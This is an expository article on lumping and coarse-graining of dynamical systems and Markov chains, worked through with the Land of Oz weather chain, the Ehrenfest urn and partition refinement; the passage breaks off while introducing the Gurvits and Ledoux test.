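# Lumping and projection of dynamical systems: when a summary has no exact dynamics of its own

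## States, summaries and the question of closed dynamics

Lumping means merging the states of a changing system into groups and then following only which group the system is in. A temperature reading merges an enormous number of molecular arrangements into one number, and an unemployment rate similarly summarises the people in a labour market. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, list lumping with aggregation, reduction, projection and coarse-graining as more or less related terms. The present value of the coarse description is usually not enough to predict its next value, and much of the theory is about what happens in that case.

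### Full states and the rules that update them

A full state describes a system completely enough that knowing the system's past would not improve a prediction of its future. For a swinging pendulum, position and velocity together form a full state. Position alone is not enough, because the pendulum passes through the same position on its way left and on its way right.

In a deterministic system, an update rule T assigns exactly one next state T(x) to each full state x. An example is a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then starts again at 0. The counter's current number determines every later number.

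The standard model for systems that involve chance is the Markov chain, which A. A. Markov introduced in 1907. The next state is random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in their textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (first published in 1960), explain that someone who knows the last outcome can neglect everything earlier when predicting the next one. They warn that this works only if we know the last outcome exactly. If we know only that the system was in one of two states, which is the kind of partial knowledge a summary gives, information about earlier steps may change the prediction.

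The transition matrix of a Markov chain is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, with one row for each present state and one column for each next state. Each row adds up to 1. The matrix and a starting distribution (the probability of beginning in each state) together determine the probability of every possible history.

Kemeny and Snell's best-known example is the weather in the Land of Oz, which never has two nice days in a row. After a nice day, rain and snow are equally likely. After a day of rain or snow, the next day has the same weather with probability 1/2, is nice with probability 1/4, and has the other kind of bad weather with probability 1/4.

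| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The probability of moving from one state to another over several days is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths between them. Rain today can lead to snow in two days by three paths, with rain, nice weather or snow tomorrow. Each has probability 1/8, so the total is 3/8. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives these sums for every pair of states. LibreTexts' *11.1*, an online textbook chapter, shows that by the sixth day the forecast is 0.4 rain, 0.2 nice and 0.4 snow to three decimal places, whatever the weather today. These are the chain's long-run shares, 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, which stay the same from one day to the next. For instance, the share of nice days tomorrow is 2/5 × 1/4 from rainy days plus 2/5 × 1/4 from snowy ones,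 which is 1/5 again.

Kemeny and Snell regard this chain as only an approximation to weather, because knowing the last two days might well lead to a different forecast than knowing only the last one. They address this by making each pair of successive days a state, which gives nine states instead of three and requires estimating new probabilities. Calling something a full state is therefore a claim about the system, and it can be false. This example treats the matrix as exact, so today's weather is the full state and yesterday's weather adds nothing to the forecast.

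### Summaries and blocks

A summary is a function f of the full state that gives many states the same value. The states that share a value form a block, and every state belongs to exactly one block. Blocks can differ greatly in size. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a box of 100 coins summarized by the number of heads. Only one arrangement of the coins has 100 heads, while about 10^29 arrangements have 50.

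Two summaries of the Oz weather are worth comparing. "Nice or not" has the blocks {nice} and {rain, snow}. "Snow or not" has the blocks {snow} and {rain, nice}. As the weather runs, each summary produces its own sequence of values, the lumped process. Here is one possible stretch of eight days:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | rain | rain | nice | snow | snow | rain | nice | rain |
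| Nice or not | not | not | nice | not | not | not | nice | not |
| Snow or not | not | not | not | snow | snow | not | not | not |

The long-run share of each block in a summary is the sum of the shares of its states. In the Oz chain, the nice/not-nice summary has shares of 1/5 and 4/5, and the snowy/not-snowy summary has shares of 2/5 and 3/5. This works for every summary of the chain, so lumping loses nothing if we only want to know how often it snows in Oz.

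Predicting a summary's value tomorrow from its value today is harder. A person who hears "not nice" cannot tell rain from snow, and a person who hears "no snow" cannot tell rain from a nice day. In both cases the two states have different rows in the matrix, so the hidden distinction affects the probabilities for tomorrow's weather. But it affects the probabilities for tomorrow's value of the summary in only one of the two cases.

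### Two routes to the next value

There are two ways to arrive at the next value of a summary. One is to update the full state and then summarise, which gives f(T(x)). The other is to summarise first and then update the summary by some rule g of its own, which gives g(f(x)). The summary is closed when there is a rule g for which the two routes agree at every full state:

f(T(x)) = g(f(x)) for all x.

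Atay and colleagues draw the two routes as the sides of a square, with time running across and the summary running down. Mathematicians say the square "commutes" when both routes give the same result.

The counter shows both outcomes. Let the summary be whether the number is odd or even. The rule g swaps the two values at every step, including the step from 5 back to 0. Now let the summary be "low" for 0, 1 and 2 and "high" for 3, 4 and 5. The states 0 and 2 are both low, but 0 goes to 1, which is low, and 2 goes to 3, which is high, so no rule can determine the next summary from "low" alone. The counter is the same in both cases, so closure is a property of the system and the summary together, not of the system alone.

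If the two routes agree over one step from every state, they agree over any number of steps. For two steps, f(T(T(x))) = g(f(T(x))) = g(g(f(x))), and the same substitution can be repeated for longer runs. Closure is valuable because a forecaster who has the first summary value can discard the full state and apply g indefinitely without error.

For a Markov chain, both routes carry probabilities instead of single states. One route multiplies a starting distribution over rain, nice and snow by the transition matrix, then adds up the results within each block. The other adds up within the blocks first, then multiplies by a smaller matrix, which is two by two for either of the Oz summaries. The summary is closed if one small matrix makes the routes agree for every starting distribution. Kemeny and Snell gave a condition for this that one can check directly on the large matrix, without trying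 every distribution.

A summary of a random system can have exact dynamics of its own, as in Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest's urn model, which has been used to explain how gases diffuse and is among LibreTexts' examples. Two urns hold four balls between them, and at each step one of the four, chosen at random, moves to the other urn. A full state lists which urn each ball is in, so there are sixteen states. Let the summary be the number of balls in the first urn. If that number is 1, the next draw picks that ball with probability 1/4 and the count falls to 0; otherwise the count rises to 2. These probabilities are the same whichever ball is in the first urn. The same reasoning works for every other count, so a five-by-five matrix over the five possible counts describes exactly how the count evolves, without tracking the sixteen full states.

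Summaries do not have closed dynamics in general. The urn model closes because its balls are interchangeable, and most groupings of states have no such symmetry. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) calls it well known that merging states "typically disrupts the Markov property". When that happens, earlier values of the summary can help predict its next value, even though earlier full states cannot.

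### Three reasons a prediction can fail

A forecast of a summary can be wrong because of chance in the system itself. In Oz, the largest entry in every row of the matrix is 1/2, so someone who knows the exact matrix and today's weather can predict tomorrow's weather correctly at most half of the time. More information about the past or present would not improve the forecast.

A forecast can also go wrong because the forecaster does not know the rules. A newcomer to Oz may have a complete record of the weather but not the transition matrix, and has to estimate its nine probabilities from the record. A longer record reduces the error in these estimates.

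Forecasts can also fail because lumping drops distinctions between states. Suppose the counter described earlier displays only "low" or "high". The system is deterministic, and the forecaster may know the update rule perfectly. But two of the three "low" states lead to "low" and the third leads to "high", so the present display alone does not determine the next one. The forecaster could resolve this by seeing the actual number, but not by studying the rule for longer.

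These failures are easy to confuse because a person who sees only the record of a summary sees surprises in all three cases. Atay and colleagues point out that lost detail can make a coarse description random even when the underlying system is deterministic, as happens with the counter. They also note that a summary can be less random than the system beneath it. In one of Kemeny and Snell's random walks, a particle moves along five positions in a row, one step left or right at random, and bounces back from either end. Every move changes the position by one, so odd and even positions alternate, and the summary "odd or even" is predictable even though the walk is random. The amount of chance in the full system is therefore a poor guide to whether a given summary can be predicted.

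The three can be separated by comparing predictions. If the forecaster knows the rules, ignorance of them adds no uncertainty. Any advantage that the best prediction from the full state then has over the best prediction from the present summary comes from dropped distinctions, and the uncertainty that remains even with the full state is chance. The theory of lumping covers when that advantage is zero, how large it can get, and how much of it a forecaster can recover from the summary's past.

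### Where the question came from

Physicists have faced a version of this question since the nineteenth century in statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of heat and matter from the motion of particles. The measured temperature and pressure of a gas are a summary that fits a vast number of microscopic states. Chakraborty explains that physicists cannot in practice know the microscopic detail, so they have to treat the motion as random.

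Loschmidt's paradox shows why the resulting coarse laws cannot be exact. Suppose a gas expands from one half of a container to fill the whole, and the velocity of every particle is then reversed. The reversal does not change the density or temperature. But Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the reversed gas retraces its path and shrinks back into one half. Two full states in the same block therefore lead to different values of the summary, and by the two-route test the summary is not closed. The usual statistical reply, which Chakraborty gives, is that the states that lead to shrinking are so rare among those that fit the summary that nobody should expect to meet one. That is a good answer for a gas with 10^23 particles, but it depends on the system's size and on how it reached its present state, so it may not hold for a smaller or more carefully arranged system.

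Probability theorists took up the exact version in the 1950s. *On Chains of Infinite Order* (1955) defined a "grouped Markov chain" by dividing the states of a chain into subsets and recording only the subset, and noted that the result is in general not Markovian. In 1958, C. J. Burke and Murray Rosenblatt asked when the result is Markovian in "A Markovian function of a Markov chain". *Hidden Markov processes in the context of symbolic dynamics* (2009) credits them with introducing the problem and solving it for reversible chains, those whose long-run behaviour has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. Kemeny and Snell's 1960 book gave the subject the word "lumpable" and a test for closure that requires only sums of entries in the transition matrix.

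## The Kemeny and Snell condition

A Markov chain is strongly lumpable if the lumped process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution, with transition probabilities that don't depend on that distribution. Kemeny and Snell proved that this holds exactly when, for every pair of blocks A and B, all states x in A have the same probability p(x, B) of moving to B in one step. This probability is the sum of the entries in x's row of the transition matrix that belong to states in B. When the condition holds, these shared values are the entries of the lumped chain's transition matrix.

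Two states in A may move to different members of B, or to the same members with different probabilities, as long as their total probabilities of moving into B are equal.

### The two weather summaries

The table gives the totals for both summaries of the Oz weather.

| Today | To nice | To not nice | To snow | To no snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Nice | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
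| Snow | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For "nice or not", the only block with more than one state is {rain, snow}. Rain and snow each lead to nice weather with probability 1/4, so the summary is closed. Kemeny and Snell set this as an exercise, and the answer is a two-by-two matrix:

| Today | Not nice tomorrow | Nice tomorrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not nice | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1 | 0 |

For "snow or not", the block to check is {rain, nice}. Rain leads to snow with probability 1/4 and nice weather leads to snow with probability 1/2, so the summary is not closed. (Nice and snow happen to have equal totals in the last two columns, but they are in different blocks, so this doesn't help.)

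### Why the condition is both sufficient and necessary

Suppose first that the totals agree within every block, and write q(A, B) for the shared probability of moving from block A to block B. An observer has watched the summary for some time and sees that it is now in A. The observer doesn't know the exact state, but the record and the starting distribution together give each state x in A some probability w(x), and these weights add up to 1. The full chain is Markov, so if the present state is x, the earlier record has no further bearing on the next step, and the system moves into B with probability p(x, B). The observer's forecast is the weighted average:

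Σ w(x) p(x, B) = q(A, B) Σ w(x) = q(A, B).

The record and the starting distribution can affect the forecast only through the weights, and the forecast no longer depends on the weights. The summary's present value is therefore enough to determine the forecast.

For the other direction, suppose that the chain is strongly lumpable, and let x and z be any two states in A. If the chain starts in x with certainty, the summary moves from A to B in its first step with probability p(x, B). If it starts in z instead, the probability is p(z, B). Strong lumpability requires the same transition probability for both starts, so p(x, B) = p(z, B).

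In Oz, a forecaster who hears "no snow" on the first day should give snow the next day a probability of 1/4 if the chain started in rain and 1/2 if it started in nice weather, so no single probability is right for both. This half of the proof requires that the chain can start in any state. A summary that fails the condition can still be Markov for certain starting distributions, which is called weak lumpability.

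*Coalescence in Markov Chains* (Grimmett and Holmes, 2025) describes a closed chain in two stages. The first stage chooses the next block using only the present block, and the second chooses a state within the new block using the exact present state. In Oz, the next day is nice with probability 1/4 after either kind of bad weather, rain or snow. If the next day isn't nice, it has the same kind of bad weather as today with probability 2/3 and the other kind with probability 1/3. The distinction between rain and snow therefore affects which kind of bad weather comes next, but not the choice of block.

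### The matrix form

Kemeny and Snell's test can be written as a single equation, VUPV = PV, which *On weak lumpability of a finite Markov chain* (Peng, 1996) lists among the equivalent forms of their theorem. P is the transition matrix. V has a row for each state and a column for each block, with a 1 where the state belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying P by V adds up the columns of P within each block, so PV is the table of totals p(x, B).

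U has a row for each block and a column for each state. Each row is a probability distribution over the states of its block, with zeros elsewhere. For "nice or not", with the states in the order rain, nice, snow, one possible U has the row (1/2, 0, 1/2) for "not nice" and the row (0, 1, 0) for "nice".

The product UPV is a matrix with one row and one column per block. U spreads each block's probability over its states, P moves it forward one step, and V adds up the result by block. Multiplying by another V on the left copies each block's row to every state in that block. The result, VUPV, is the table of totals PV with each state's row replaced by the average row for its block. The equation VUPV = PV therefore holds exactly when the rows of PV within each block are already equal.

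With equal weights, the average row for "not nice" in the closed summary is (3/4, 1/4), the same as the rows for rain and snow. For "snow or not", the probabilities of no snow and snow tomorrow are (3/4, 1/4) after rain and (1/2, 1/2) after nice weather. Their average is (5/8, 3/8), which matches neither.

The choice of weights in U doesn't affect whether the test passes, but it does affect the small matrix when the test fails. Rain is twice as common as nice weather in the long run, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are as reasonable as equal ones. They give snow a probability of 1/3 after a day without snow, instead of 3/8. For "nice or not", every choice of weights gives the same matrix. In *Coarse-Graining Open Markov Processes*, Baez and Courser (2018) use this independence from the weights to define lumpability for continuous-time chains, where a matrix of transition rates replaces P. They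 call the matrix that adds up states the collector and the one that spreads blocks out the distributor, so a process is lumpable if the reduced process does not depend on the distributor.

Peng notes that if the equation holds for P, it also holds for any power of P, so agreement over one step carries over to longer periods, as with the two routes. Squaring the nice/not-nice matrix gives a probability of 3/16 that the day after tomorrow is nice if today is not. The full matrix gives the same answer. Starting from rain, the path through another rainy day contributes 1/8 and the path through snow contributes 1/16.

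### Deterministic and linear systems

A deterministic system is a Markov chain in which every row of the matrix has a single 1. The total p(x, B) is then 1 if the successor of x lies in B and 0 otherwise, and the condition becomes: states with equal summaries must have successors with equal summaries. In the notation of the two routes,

if f(x) = f(z), then f(T(x)) = f(T(z)).

When this holds, we can define the summary's own rule g by picking any state with the given summary value, updating it and summarising the result, because the choice of state makes no difference. For instance, the remainder after division by 3 is closed on the counter that runs from 0 to 5. The numbers 1 and 4 both have remainder 1, and their successors 2 and 5 both have remainder 2.

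Many models in physics and engineering are linear. The full state x is a list of numbers, the next state is x' = Ax for some matrix A, and the summary is y = Cx for a matrix C with fewer rows than columns. Two states have the same summary when their difference d satisfies Cd = 0, which means that d is in the kernel of C. After one step their difference is Ad, so their summaries still agree only if Ad is also in the kernel. The summary is closed exactly when A maps the kernel of C into itself.

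Suppose a saver has two bank accounts that pay 2% and 5% a year, and the summary is the total balance. Moving 100 from the first account to the second leaves today's total unchanged. A year later, the first account holds 102 less than it would have without the transfer and the second holds 105 more, so the total is 3 higher. Today's total therefore does not determine next year's, which means the total is not closed. If both accounts pay 5%, the changes are −105 and +105, and the total is closed because it grows by 5% a year however the money is divided.

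The same condition applies to linear differential equations, where x' is the rate of change of the state. For a pendulum with small swings, position alone does not satisfy it. The kernel of the map from state to position consists of differences in velocity, and two states that differ only in velocity have positions that change at different rates.

A Markov chain is linear if we treat the probability distribution as the state, since one step multiplies it by P. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A Dual Eigenvector Condition for Strong Lumpability of Markov Chains*, point out that lumpability is therefore an example of a general result about reducing linear systems. The kernel here consists of shifts of probability within blocks. In the nice/not-nice summary, such a shift moves probability from snow to rain, written (1, 0, −1). One step of the chain turns it into (1/4, 0, −1/4), which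 is still a shift between rain and snow. In the snow/no-snow summary, the shift from nice to rain is (1, −1, 0), and one step turns it into (0, 1/4, −1/4). This changes the probability of snow, so the result is not in the kernel.

### Symmetry as a reason for closure

A summary is closed exactly when the totals agree, and often they agree because of a symmetry. Atay and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on relabellings of the states that leave every transition probability unchanged. If such relabellings can carry any state in a block to any other state in the same block, and never move a state out of its block, then the summary is closed. This is because when a relabelling carries x to z, each move from x into B corresponds to an equally likely move from z into B, so the totals are equal.

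Swapping the names "rain" and "snow" leaves the Oz matrix unchanged, which is why the summary "nice or not" has exact dynamics of its own. In the urn model, renaming the balls likewise leaves the matrix unchanged.

Atay and colleagues apply this approach to agent-based models, which simulate a population of individuals who follow simple rules. In one class of these models, each step selects a pair of agents, and the first updates its state in response to the second's. Under the simplest rule, the first agent copies the second's opinion. With 100 agents and two possible opinions, there are 2^100 full states. If every pair is equally likely to meet, renaming the agents does not change the dynamics, so the number of agents who hold the first opinion is closed and has only 101 possible values. When k agents hold it, the count rises by one with probability k(100 − k)/9,900 and falls by one with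 the same probability.

A social network usually breaks the symmetry. Put four agents in a line, where each can copy only a neighbour, and let two hold opinion a and two hold b. In the arrangement aabb, only the middle pair of neighbours disagree, so the count changes with probability 1/3. In abab, every pair of neighbours disagree, so it changes with probability 1. Both arrangements have a count of two, so the count alone no longer determines the probability that it will change. Modelling public opinion with a single percentage therefore assumes that the population is well-mixed or nearly so.

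Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. Suppose the Oz matrix had a rainy day followed by rain with probability 3/4, nice weather with probability 1/4, and never snow. Rain and snow would no longer be interchangeable, but both would still lead to nice weather with probability 1/4, so "nice or not" would still be closed.

### Finding closed summaries with eigenvectors

Kemeny and Snell's condition works well for checking a proposed summary but is much less useful for finding one, because there are so many ways to divide the states into blocks. Three states have 5 possible partitions, ten have 115,975, and twenty have more than 50 trillion.

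One way to search is to use the eigenvectors of the transition matrix. A right eigenvector of P assigns a number u(x) to each state in such a way that the expected number after one step is always the same multiple λ of the present number. The multiple λ is its eigenvalue. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup proved that a partition into M blocks is closed exactly when there are M linearly independent right eigenvectors that are constant on every block. Linearly independent means that none of them is a combination of the others. (The theorem assumes that P has a full set of eigenvectors, as most matrices do.)

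The Oz matrix has three:

| Eigenvalue | Rain | Nice | Snow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1/4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

The eigenvectors for 1 and −1/4 both have equal entries for rain and snow. "Nice or not" has two blocks, so these two eigenvectors are enough to make it closed. A closed "snow or not" would need a second eigenvector with equal entries for rain and nice weather, and there isn't one. "Rain or not" isn't closed for the same reason. "Nice or not" is therefore the only closed summary for Oz, apart from the trivial ones that keep every state separate or merge them all.

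An earlier criterion uses left eigenvectors, which are patterns of probability that one step of the chain only rescales. Barr and Thomas published it in 1977 in *An Eigenvector Condition for Markov Chain Lumpability*, arguing that existing conditions were hard to verify for large matrices. As Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup describe it, every eigenvalue of the lumped matrix must also be an eigenvalue of P, and the entries of the left eigenvectors for P's remaining eigenvalues must add up to zero within each block. In Oz, the nice/not-nice matrix lacks P's eigenvalue 1/4, and the entries of the corresponding left eigenvector, (1, 0, −1), add up to zero over rain and snow. But this condition is necessary, not sufficient, and using it means searching for groups of entries that cancel, which is much harder than looking for equal entries in the right eigenvectors.

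Even so, the eigenvectors can yield many closed partitions. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup list ten for an eight-state chain from community ecology, including the two trivial ones. Some of them require suitable combinations of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, and many are not refinements of one another. In the extreme case of a chain that never leaves its starting state, every partition is closed. Closure therefore does not always single out one right coarse description of a system.

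### Partition refinement

Most people who want a closed summary already know what it has to report. They want to predict snow, say, and are willing to track extra distinctions if necessary. The problem is then to find the coarsest closed summary that still determines the one they care about, and this always has a unique answer. Partition refinement finds it:

1. Start with the blocks of the summary of interest.
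2. For every state, compute the total probability of moving into each current block.
3. Split each block so that states stay together only if all their totals agree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new blocks until nothing splits.

The procedure has to stop, because every round that changes anything adds at least one block and there are finitely many states. When it stops, all states in the same block have the same total probability of moving into any given block, so the final summary is closed, by Kemeny and Snell's theorem.

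The resulting summary is also the coarsest closed summary that determines the original one. If any other such summary merges two states, those states have the same totals into each of its blocks. The procedure's starting blocks are unions of those blocks, so the two states also have the same totals into each starting block, and the first round cannot separate them. After that round, the procedure's blocks are still unions of the other summary's blocks, so the same argument applies to every later round.

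Refining the partition "snow or not" takes one round. Rain and nice weather lead to snow with different probabilities, so the block {rain, nice} splits, which leaves the full three-state chain. An exact one-step rule that reports snow and works from every starting distribution therefore has to track all three states.

In the urn model, the procedure stops earlier. Suppose we care only about whether the first urn is empty. The table groups the sixteen full states by the number of balls in that urn.

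| Round | Groups after the round | Reason for the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0; 1–4 | |
| 1 | 0; 1; 2–4 | With one ball, the urn empties with probability 1/4; with more, it cannot empty in one step |
| 2 | 0; 1; 2; 3–4 | With two balls, the count falls to one with probability 1/2; with more, it cannot |
| 3 | 0; 1; 2; 3; 4 | With three balls, the count falls to two with probability 3/4; with four, it cannot |
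| 4 | No change | |

Exact dynamics for a yes-or-no question about the urn require five blocks rather than the full sixteen. The procedure recovers the number of balls as the natural variable without requiring us to specify that the balls are interchangeable.

Computer scientists developed the same idea for automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols, change state with each symbol, and then accept or reject the string. Two states are equivalent if no further input would lead one to accept and the other to reject, and merging equivalent states gives the smallest machine that accepts the same strings. Edward Moore's 1956 algorithm starts with two blocks, the accepting states and the rejecting states, and splits them until nothing changes. John Hopcroft's 1971 version takes time roughly proportional to n log n for n states. In Larsen and Skou's probabilistic bisimulation, equivalent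 states must have the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states under every available action. For a Markov chain, which has no actions to choose between, this is the same as strong lumpability.

All of these methods require exact equality. If an analyst estimates the transition probabilities from data, two totals that should be equal will almost always differ slightly, and the procedure will split nearly every group of states. Practical versions therefore need a tolerance, which raises the separate question of how close to closed a summary is.

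### How rare closure is

Exactly closed summaries are unusual. Gurvits and Ledoux (2005), in *Markov property for a function of a Markov chain*, give a linear-algebra criterion for when a summary of a chain is Markov. They show that the transition matrices that satisfy it are nowhere dense among all transition matrices, so every region of the space of matrices, however small, contains a smaller region with no such matrix. A closed summary can therefore stop being closed after an arbitrarily small change to the transition probabilities.

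The Kemeny and Snell condition is restrictive because it requires exact equalities between transition probabilities. Lumping the weather in Oz into "nice or not" requires one equation, which says that rain and snow lead to nice weather with equal probability. The full matrix has six free probabilities, so the matrices that satisfy this equation form a five-dimensional subset of a six-dimensional space. In general, N states in M blocks give (N − M)(M − 1) equations, so 100 states in 10 blocks give 810.

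For any given summary, the lumpable chains also form a null set, which is a set of zero volume, and Geiger (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*, calls lumpability "quite rare" for this reason. Being nowhere dense would not by itself make these chains unlikely to be met, since some nowhere dense sets have positive volume.

Grimmett and Holmes show that a random chain almost surely has no closed summaries except the trivial ones. They fill a matrix with independent random numbers between 0 and 1, then divide each row by its sum to make it a transition matrix. Any non-trivial summary has a block T that contains at least two states but not all of them. For the summary to be closed, every state in T must have the same probability of staying in T. These probabilities come from separate rows, so they are independent and continuously distributed, and the chance that two of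 them are equal is zero. There are only finitely many possible blocks, so the chance that any of them meets this condition is also zero.

However, nobody draws the systems they study in this way. By assumption, the urn model's balls all obey the same rule and the agents in a well-mixed population are interchangeable. Engineers also build closure in deliberately. A digital circuit treats a range of voltages as the same bit, and it is designed so that the next bit doesn't depend on where in that range the voltage was.

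Some summaries also stay closed under large changes to the probabilities, provided that impossible moves remain impossible. In Kemeny and Snell's random walk, "odd or even" is closed whatever the chances of stepping left or right. It would no longer be closed if the particle had even a small chance of standing still in just one position. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, give a similar result for summaries whose next value depends on several recent values. Their sufficient condition depends only on which transitions are possible, and they describe it as holding on non-trivial lower-dimensional subspaces of the transition matrices. These subspaces still have zero volume, but a system with strict rules about which states can follow which may well lie in one.

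This reply seems right, but it applies only to summaries that fit the system's structure. The Oz matrix stays the same if rain and snow are swapped, but "snow or not" still fails because it separates those two states. People often choose a summary because it is easy to measure or because they care about the answer, and neither is a reason to expect equal totals. Symmetries in real systems are also usually approximate, because balls differ slightly in weight and people are not interchangeable. Without a specific reason to expect closure, such as a symmetry, a design or a rule about which moves are possible, it is sensible to assume that a summary is not exactly closed.

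## Summaries that close only from some starting points

A summary that fails Kemeny and Snell's condition may still be good enough for a system that starts only in certain ways. Weak lumpability requires the lumped process to be a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution, rather than all. Peng traces the idea to Kemeny and Snell's book. Every strongly lumpable chain is also weakly lumpable, so the interesting cases are those that are only weakly lumpable.

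### A chain with steady hidden odds

Here is a small example, with the blocks {1} and {2, 3}:

| Present state | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

State 2 never moves to state 1, while state 3 does so with probability 7/8, so the strong condition fails by a wide margin.

Suppose the chain starts in state 1, and an observer sees only which block it is in. From state 1 the chain is twice as likely to enter state 3 as state 2. When the observer sees it enter {2, 3}, the chain is therefore in state 2 with probability 1/3 and in state 3 with probability 2/3. It returns to state 1 at the next step with probability 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12.

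If the chain stays in the block instead, the observer has to update the odds of states 2 and 3. The probability of staying and being in state 2 is 1/3 × 1/6 + 2/3 × 1/8 = 5/36, and for state 3 it is 1/3 × 5/6 = 10/36. State 3 is still twice as likely as state 2, so the probability of moving to state 1 is 7/12 again. The same calculation applies at every later step while the chain stays in the block.

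Anyone who could tell states 2 and 3 apart would make much better forecasts, and the chain keeps moving between them. But the record of the summary gives no information about which of the two the chain is in, so the observer's odds never change. Under strong lumpability, the observer's weights w(x) don't matter, because the probabilities p(x, B) are equal within a block. In this chain the p(x, B) are very unequal, but the weights are the same every time.

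### The Rogers and Pitman condition

Rogers and Pitman (1981), in *Markov Functions*, proved a simple sufficient condition for a function of a Markov process to be Markov, and used it to study diffusions, which are continuous random motions. For a finite chain the condition is

LP = QL.

P is the full transition matrix and Q is the lumped one. L has one row for each block, which gives the probability of each state when the chain is in that block, so L is one choice of the matrix U from the previous section. In the example, L has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), and Q has the rows (1/4, 3/4) and (7/12, 5/12).

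In the equation, LP spreads a block's probability over its states and then runs the full chain for one step, while QL runs the lumped chain for one step and then spreads the result over states. For the block {1}, both give (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). For {2, 3}, LP gives the numbers we just calculated, (7/12, 5/36, 10/36). QL gives 7/12 for state 1 and divides the remaining 5/12 between states 2 and 3 in the ratio 1 to 2, which also gives 5/36 and 10/36.

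When the equation holds, an observer whose odds match L before a step also has odds that match L after it, whichever block the chain enters. The lumped process is therefore a Markov chain for every starting distribution that has L's odds inside each block. Peng lists an equivalent condition, UPVU = UP, among Kemeny and Snell's results. (UPV is the lumped matrix Q, so this is the same equation with U in place of L.)

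The condition is not necessary, because the odds can change without affecting the forecast. In the altered Oz matrix from the previous section, rain is never followed by snow. Rain and snow are equally likely on the day after a nice day. If the day after that is not nice either, rain is twice as likely as snow. The odds have changed, but "nice or not" is strongly lumpable for this matrix too.

### Exact lumpability and reversed time

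In the simplest case of steady odds, all the states in a block are equally likely. Marin and Rossi, in *On the relations between Markov chain lumpability and reversibility*, give a condition that guarantees this, which they call exact lumpability and credit to Schweitzer. They state it for continuous time, but it works the same way for single steps. For any blocks K and B, the sum of p(x, y) over all x in K must be the same for every state y in B. These sums are taken over parts of the transition matrix's columns, rather than parts of its rows as in the strong condition.

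Suppose every state in block B has the same total inflow from block K. If the states in K are equally likely, the probability of moving to a particular state y in B is y's total inflow from K divided by the number of states in K. This probability is the same for every y in B, so to an observer who sees the chain move from K to B, the states in B are equally likely. In Oz, rain and snow each receive 1/2 from nice weather and 3/4 from the block {rain, snow}, so "nice or not" is exactly lumpable as well as strongly lumpable.

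*Weak Lumping of Left-Invariant Random Walks on Left Cosets of Finite Groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) uses "exact" more broadly. Its definition requires the relative probabilities of the states within each block to stay at their long-run values, which need not be equal. The three-state chain satisfies this definition but not Marin and Rossi's. Its long-run shares are 7/16, 3/16 and 6/16, so state 3 is twice as common as state 2.

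Exact lumpability has a close connection to running the chain backwards. In a long record of the three-state chain, we can ask which state came before the present one:

| Present state | Came from 1 | Came from 2 | Came from 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 7/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 0 |

In the reversed chain, states 2 and 3 each lead to state 1 with probability 7/12, so that chain is strongly lumpable. Marin and Rossi prove that an exact lumping always becomes a strong one under reversal. Under their narrower definition of exact lumping, a strong lumping need not become exact, because states in the same block may have unequal long-run shares. Crane and colleagues use the broader definition and show that a chain has either property if and only if its reversal has the other, provided that every state has a positive long-run share.

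If we already know the present summary, strong lumpability means that the full state gives no further information about the summary's future, and exact lumpability means that the summary's past gives no further information about the full state.

Suppose the full state is the order of a deck of cards and the summary is the top card. In the random-to-top shuffle, the dealer picks a card at random and puts it on top. Every card is equally likely to be the next top card, whatever the order of the deck, so the summary is strongly lumpable. In the reverse, the top-to-random shuffle, the dealer takes the top card and puts it back in a random place. The second card usually becomes the new top card, so the next top card depends on the hidden order. But if the deck starts in a uniformly random order, the cards below the top one stay in a uniformly random order given all the top cards the observer has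 seen, which makes this an exact lumping.

If a chain has the same long-run statistics forward and backward in time, any weakly lumpable summary is also strongly lumpable. Burke and Rosenblatt proved this for a chain that starts from its long-run distribution, provided that distribution gives every state positive probability. The Oz weather chain meets these conditions, and "snow or not" is not strongly lumpable, so the summary isn't Markov from the long-run distribution. A result in the next part of this section rules out every other starting distribution.

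### The Gurvits and Ledoux test

Gurvits and Ledoux found a necessary and sufficient condition for a summary to close, which applies to any finite chain and any starting distribution. Crane and colleagues' version starts with the probability distributions over full states that an observer could infer from any possible record of the summary. Let V be the set of all linear combinations of these distributions. V is the smallest linear space that contains the starting distribution and that we cannot leave by running the chain for a step or restricting to one block.

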